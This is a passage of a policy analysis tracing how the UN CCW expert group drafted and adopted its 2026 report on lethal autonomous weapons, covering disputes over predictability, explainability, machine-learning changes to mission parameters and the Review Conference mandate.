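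Under paragraph 7C, the provision on machine learning, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This addresses a weapon that changes how it selects targets after launch, the case on which the ICRC has been most consistent. It does not affect a classifier that developers freeze before use.

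The clause was stronger in earlier drafts. In July 2024 it said what states "must" do, covered any modification, and required "appropriate control and human judgement". The May 2025 version, as in den Bosch summarised it, still covered any modification. By December the word "significantly" had been added to limit which modifications counted, and "human intervention" had replaced judgement and control. A person can intervene by pressing a button to accept a change without considering it. According to Acheson, the reference to significant modification raised concern in January.

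The term "mission parameters" may be a bigger problem, because the text does not define it. If it means the settings an operator enters, such as the search area, the flight time and the instruction to attack troop carriers, a learning munition could leave all of them unchanged but start classifying many more civilian trucks as troop carriers. A clause about changes to the target profile, or to the model that recognises targets, would address this directly.

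### The missing adjectives

The July and November 2024 drafts required effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", but the December 2025 draft omitted this requirement. In den Bosch told the January consultation that he had streamlined Box III to avoid duplication and had separated legal from ethical obligations. Avoiding duplication is a plausible reason for dropping "predictable", since the text still required users to anticipate effects, but a poor one for dropping "explainable", since no other provision required that.

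Some delegations also objected to the words themselves. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch acknowledged in September 2026 that some delegations, which he did not name, did not see such terms as agreed under IHL or as having a shared interpretation. The objection is accurate about IHL, whose rules on indiscriminate attacks do not mention explanation. Whether that is a reason to leave the word out depends on the purpose of the text.

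That question divided delegations at the session of 2–6 March 2026, which Varella (2026) describes in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*. Some delegations opposed concepts that are not in existing IHL, particularly human control. Pakistan replied that states should judge the safeguards by whether they can meet the challenges of this century, whatever the wording of older treaties. The ICRC argued that the text should clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures for the problems these weapons raise. States would seem to have little need for a new instrument that could contain only terms they had already agreed.

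The United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations considered insufficient. The proposal would shift attention from the weapon to the user's state of mind. It has the same weakness as the good-faith standard in the draft articles, which a commander could meet when using a weapon in winter despite knowing only its summer test results.

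Observers led the public effort to restore the missing words. Some had complained in January that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been removed, and one delegation wanted a prohibition of unpredictable systems. In March, Stop Killer Robots argued that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects depends on all four properties. It asked states to return them to Box III or, failing that, to put them in Box IV, where they would have been recommendations. Belgium wanted part of the same thing for a military reason. Its delegate told the closing meeting that commanders demand systems with "predictable and controllable effects" because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong.

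During that week, more governments said they were ready to negotiate on the text. Varella counted over 40 at the start and over 70 by the end, after others, including a group of African states, had joined. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the total included 66 CCW parties by August, just over half the membership. Belgium warned against losing the text in a "consensus spree" of deletions, and Pakistan asked the chair to avoid another night like the one in May 2023. Russia promised its support but asked for a draft report by early June to give its ministries time to study it. It added that a failure to agree on recommendations for the Review Conference would not be a tragedy.

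In den Bosch closed the session by promising a new version without boxes. He issued it on 5 June 2026, and delegations held informal consultations in Geneva on 19 June. The words "predictable" and "explainable" had returned to the text by the time the group considered the draft report he circulated on 7 July.

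## The September 2026 report and the Review Conference decision

On 7 July 2026 the GGE's chair, in den Bosch, circulated a draft report that kept the ban on using LAWS whose effects nobody can foresee and again included a call for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The GGE had one session left, from 31 August to 4 September, to agree on a report by consensus. It adopted one, but the chair first dropped the provision on building unlawful weapons and the word "explainable", and governments were still arguing about much of the rest a day before the deadline.

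### The ICRC's reading of the July draft

Paragraphs 32 and 39(c) of the July draft contained most of what remained of the ICRC's 2021 recommendation. Paragraph 32 prohibited the use of LAWS where their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, the same test as in the GGE on LAWS text of December 2025. Under paragraph 39(c), states should ensure that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets are adequately predictable and reliable, and also traceable and explainable. This was an improvement on the 2024 drafts, which had applied the same adjectives to a weapon's effects.

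In its working paper for the session, the ICRC argues that paragraph 32, together with 39(c), puts IHL's prohibitions of indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks into practice. Combining them is sensible because paragraph 32 restrains the commander on the day of an attack, while 39(c) concerns the people who build and test the weapon years earlier. If nobody had tested the loitering munition's classifier in snow, 39(c) would give reviewers a reason to send the weapon back before any commander had to decide whether to launch it in January. But the ICRC overstates 39(c) when it writes of "requirements", because the paragraph listed things that states "should" do. Even if 39(c) had been binding, it would not have stopped an army from fielding a weapon whose behaviour it could not explain.

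The ICRC considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027, but wanted two additions. One would ban developing or using LAWS that react to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording similar to the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC cites the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, the possible use of such weapons by police forces, which under human rights law may use force only when absolutely necessary, and the possibility that armed groups might acquire or modify them.

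The other addition would limit LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A munition might recognise this bus exactly as its developers intended and still kill civilians, so a more predictable classifier would not prevent this.

The ICRC's 2021 recommendation covered both design and use, but the ICRC did not ask states to extend paragraph 32 from use to design. It relied instead on paragraph 34, which dealt with manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring LAWS that nobody can use in compliance with IHL.

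### The loss of paragraph 34

In den Bosch had tested alternative wording in three rounds of consultations in August, and he opened the session by reminding delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours (transcript in United Nations). On the morning of Thursday 3 September he circulated a revised draft without paragraph 34. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting, which has no official status, he left the paragraph out because some delegations could not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, and because replacing it with "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He added that the matter might return in future negotiations.

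His first reason describes a real obstacle. The second is less convincing, because there is little existing law to weaken beyond the duty to review new weapons. A provision using "should" would have been weak, but it would have kept the subject in the text for later negotiators.

Ten governments, including Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba and Germany, expressed regret or concern about the deletion, but none threatened to block the report over it. Germany said for the record that it still regards manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer as an integral part of future negotiations.

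According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, an observer from Nottingham University proposed a replacement under which states should refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS prohibited in paragraphs 31 and 32. This was stricter than the old paragraph 34 because it tied the purchase of a weapon to the test of foreseeable effects rather than to whether someone could imagine a lawful use for it. But paragraph 32 prohibits a use in particular circumstances, and the same munition can fail the test over a town and pass it at sea. A government would therefore not know from paragraph 32 alone whether it was allowed to buy that munition.

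The revised draft kept paragraph 47, on the design phase, which was meant to ensure that developers take the prohibitions and other rules into account. Russia called it redundant and asked to delete it. Brazil replied that no other paragraph served this purpose, and that design is the most critical phase for later compliance. Pakistan's delegate thought that delegations could accept a little redundancy.

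### The dispute over 39(c)

Paragraph 39(c) also changed that Thursday. The revision removed "explainable" and moved "predictable" to a later part of the sentence, where it had no qualifier, and "adequately" now qualified only "reliable". In den Bosch said he had tried to clarify what the concepts meant in this context, since some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked states to preserve all four properties, and in the afternoon Austria, Chile, Pakistan, Peru and Stop Killer Robots regretted or questioned the removal of "explainable".

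How much the draft lost depends on what the words mean, and the draft had never defined them. The Nottingham observer offered definitions that make the comparison with the ICRC's 2021 wording easier.

| Property | Definition proposed by the Nottingham observer | Nearest term in the ICRC's 2021 test | Revised draft, 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Someone can record, retain and reconstruct the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour | "Explained", in part | Kept |
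| Reliable | The probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the anticipated effects | None | Kept, with "adequately" |
| Predictable | People can reliably anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use | "Predicted" | Kept, without "adequately" |
| Explainable | People can understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use | "Understood" and "explained" | Removed |

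On these definitions, traceability would give investigators a record of what the sensors measured and how the software classified it, which is the most useful evidence after a strike on a bus. Deleting "explainable" therefore did less harm to accountability than it first seems, provided that "traceable" stayed. But Israel objected to "traceable" in particular. It said that nobody knew what standard such terms set or how they related to IHL, and it supported an American proposal to delete all of 39(c).

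The United States was willing to keep working on the concepts but expected that to take much more time. Its broader complaint was that paragraphs 39 to 41, on testing, understanding and bias, didn't state the purpose of the measures, and it wanted an explicit link to compliance with IHL. Pakistan and Ireland were open to this. Such a link would barely weaken the term "predictable". Switzerland asked how a state could assess collateral damage if it could not predict a system's effects. It also observed that a paragraph using "should" could go beyond what IHL already requires.

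Turkey's delegate raised a narrower objection, arguing that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", "reasonably" or "sufficiently". Pakistan immediately agreed that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. The ICRC had included "sufficiently" in its recommendation from the start. However, even adequate predictability may be impossible if a weapon keeps learning during an attack, and the ICRC would treat that as grounds for a ban rather than a lower standard.

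This part of the dispute was easy to settle because both sides could accept an adverb. The United States and Israel, however, objected to including the terms at all, which an adverb could not resolve. Ireland asked to keep the concepts in some form so that later negotiators could carry them forward. In den Bosch deferred the paragraph.

### Weapons that change

The revised draft also touched on machine learning, in a provision derived from the December one against "significantly" modifying mission parameters without human intervention. The chair had used "material" for such changes throughout the text because he found "substantially" ambiguous, but "material" seems no clearer. For example, if a munition began to classify slightly different vehicles as troop carriers, the army using it could call the change immaterial until the munition struck the wrong vehicle.

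Paragraph 38(b) called for a legal review of modifications to a weapon, which would have mattered for a classifier that engineers retrain between missions. The United States said it could not accept the subparagraph, and Russia called it redundant. The United Kingdom pointed out that the draft would have lawyers review whether the modification complied with IHL, when they should review whether the modified weapon could still be used in compliance with it. Brazil, which considered the paragraph central, recalled an earlier American suggestion based on changes to the circumstances in which forces can lawfully use a weapon. That approach might work well for distribution shift, because a weapon moved from summer fields to a snowy town may need a new review even if its software stays the same.

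The rule on incidents had also become less detailed. In December it required states to have effective mechanisms to investigate, report and act on possible violations. By 3 September it no longer included those verbs, and the United Kingdom pointed out that the sentence now seemed to lack an object. The chair explained that he wanted to keep the essence without interfering in states' internal affairs.

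### The prohibitions on the last two days

Paragraph 31 prohibited the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used", and said the change was only stylistic. India sympathised. Norway accepted that the two versions express more or less the same rule, but wanted the word "prohibition" because the text was supposed to supply elements for a future instrument. Austria, Cuba, Panama, Peru and Switzerland supported Norway, several because the word marks the first tier of the two-tier approach.

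The paragraph on unforeseeable effects, the text closest to the ICRC's recommendation, also went into the final day without agreement. Russia proposed adding a passage from the GGE's 2019 report, under which states must consider risks such as civilian casualties, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists while they design, test and deploy LAWS. A duty to consider risks is much weaker than a duty to refrain from an attack, but the passage was an addition and would not have replaced the ban. The United States said that it had long had technical concerns about paragraphs 32 and 33, that they overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs, and that it would have significant edits to both. In den Bosch set them aside as well.

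Delegates did most of the remaining work in informal meetings. A statement by Turkey on Friday 4 September, shortly before the end, shows some of the results (transcript in United Nations). Its delegate counted paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that use "must", which suggests that Russia got its "must not be used". She also cited paragraph 37 on legal reviews and 36(d) on mission parameters, each one number lower than on Thursday, so delegates had deleted an earlier paragraph or merged two. They may have done this to 32 and 33, as the American complaint about overlap suggests, or to the paragraphs on human judgement and control, which they had been negotiating in the evenings.

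It is unclear from the numbering whether the clause on effects kept its wording. The July phrase "cannot be anticipated and limited" is good evidence of what most governments would have accepted, but it doesn't prove that all of them adopted it. There is clearer evidence that 39(c) lost wording. Liivoja wrote in October that the GGE never agreed on "adequately predictable", so at least that phrase did not make it into the report.

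In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially still being on the same day. UNODA (2026) lists the resulting report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Its official date is Friday, 4 September, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on Saturday, 5 September.

The following week, in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the Review Conference, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report affirms that IHL applies to LAWS, contains related prohibitions and regulations, and requires "control and human judgement". In that phrase "human" qualifies only "judgement", but Human Rights Watch had wanted it to qualify "control" as well. He added that a broad range of measures to reduce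 risk is based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

That last requirement is the clearest trace of the ICRC's "understood" in the adopted report, but it only requires states to ensure that a weapon *can* be understood. The ICRC's 2024 submission had put the duty to understand the weapon on the user. The chair changed the opening of paragraph 39 on Thursday because, he said, understanding is difficult to ensure. A munition with a clear manual and a well-documented classifier would meet the new standard even if the officer who launched it had read neither.

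### Turkey's conditions

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the set of elements creates no new legal obligations. It said that "must" in the text reflects duties a state already has, and that Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, does not concede that these formulations are customary law. In its view, the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant human control, and nothing in the report obliges a state to share source code or training data. Turkey also repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

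The condition on custom matters most for the rule on effects that nobody can limit, because that rule's customary status is less certain. A state outside the Protocol could accept the September text and still maintain that the rule doesn't bind it. A treaty would settle the question for the states that joined, but a consensus report that each government reads in light of its own obligations does not.

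Turkey's reading of 36(d) is just as important for machine learning. In Turkey's view, the provision does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. That is reasonable for a munition that steers around a storm, but it is also compatible with the narrow reading of "mission parameters", under which a munition could change what it classifies as a troop carrier during flight.

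Other governments had reservations because they wanted the draft to go further. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone" that hardly reflected Norway's ambitions. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

### What the prohibitions apply to

Every prohibition in the report depends on paragraph 25, which describes a LAWS as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". Together they must be "capable" of finding, choosing and striking a target without the operator stepping in, and "in a way that results in loss of life". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls the description a mixed success that leaves key questions unresolved. An earlier version by the chair, which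 Sari quotes in a longer paper on target selection (2026), referred to "functionally integrated" components and did not mention loss of life.

Sari's doubts begin with the phrase "operating together". Under the earlier term, "functional integration", a component counted only if the weapon needed it. A launcher counted because the missile cannot fly without it, but a military weather station did not, because the battery can fire without its data. In den Bosch told the group that the new phrase means the same and avoids a term that delegations understood in different ways. Sari is not persuaded. In a network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. The combination can change from one strike to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the LAWS.

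This creates a problem for any test of foreseeable effects. Suppose an army tests a drone's camera with one classifier and one gun, and learns how often the three together mistake a civilian truck for a troop carrier. If the network later pairs the same gun with a different camera, the test result no longer applies to the system in use. Sari also infers from the word "capable" that sensors and computers that *may* feed into an autonomous strike could count as parts of a weapon, and that states might then have to review them under article 36. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether governments intended it.

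The draft description's limit to loss of life would exclude few weapons with an explosive warhead. The Nottingham observer objected on Thursday that the description put weapons that kill above those that injure people or destroy objects, although IHL protects both civilians and civilian property. On Friday, however, in den Bosch recorded the understanding that "capable" governs the whole description and that a system's purpose or primary function is irrelevant. A munition meant to destroy radars is therefore included, because it can kill a technician.

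Another of the chair's understandings could exclude more, because under it the description does not cover a weapon directed at a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that is given only a category of target and left to find members of it remains a LAWS. A commander who sends the loitering munition to find troop carriers anywhere in a valley is using a LAWS. One who sends it against a column that scouts have just reported on the north road may not be, even though the same classifier must distinguish the column's carriers from civilian trucks in the traffic. General IHL would apply to both attacks, but the report's additional rules would apply only to the first.

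### Appeals and votes

Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their joint appeal on 25 August, a week before the session. In October 2023 they had asked for a finished treaty by 2026, but they were now asking governments to begin negotiations. The passage quoted in the ICRC's working paper calls the Review Conference "the clearest path available" for states to decide to negotiate a binding instrument.

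Support outside the consensus system was large and growing. In the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, and 163 did so in October 2026. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. Voting for these resolutions also doesn't mean that a government accepts the ICRC's test. In the preamble to resolution 80/57, the Assembly reaffirms that no one may use a weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, the same near-tautology that the GGE had adopted in 2023. It also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances, a point the United States and its partners had long made.

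The GGE's report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue. This left open whether the group should negotiate or keep discussing, and governments disagreed on that in the preparatory committee. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and warned that "another deliberative mandate" would not resolve the issues that remained after the last week. Russia wanted a new mandate under which the group remained a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and held that each state should decide on the forms of human control. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that built on the report and could command broad support. China asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, without saying what it should contain.

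### The Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In August it had counted a little over 70 that were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, although supporting a treaty in principle is easier than accepting a particular draft. On 18 November the ICRC warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

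On the last day, governments gave the GGE two more years to elaborate an instrument. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). According to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*), the drafting will continue until 2028, and the conference left it to the group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding.

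From 2024 to 2026 the group formulated elements of an instrument. Its new task, writing the instrument itself, goes somewhat further. The outcome falls between the negotiating mandate Austria wanted and the discussion-only forum Russia wanted. The ICRC had hoped for a faster timetable, with treaty negotiations in 2027.

The decision on legal force is harder to assess. Because the GGE works by consensus, Turkey, Russia or any other member can block a recommendation for a treaty, and a government that expects to do so loses little by letting the drafting go on. Leaving the question open also affects the drafting. In September some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the United States would accept "must" only where it thought the law already imposed the duty. Until governments know whether the instrument will bind them, they have reason to repeat that argument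 over every verb, including the verb in the rule against attacks with unforeseeable effects.
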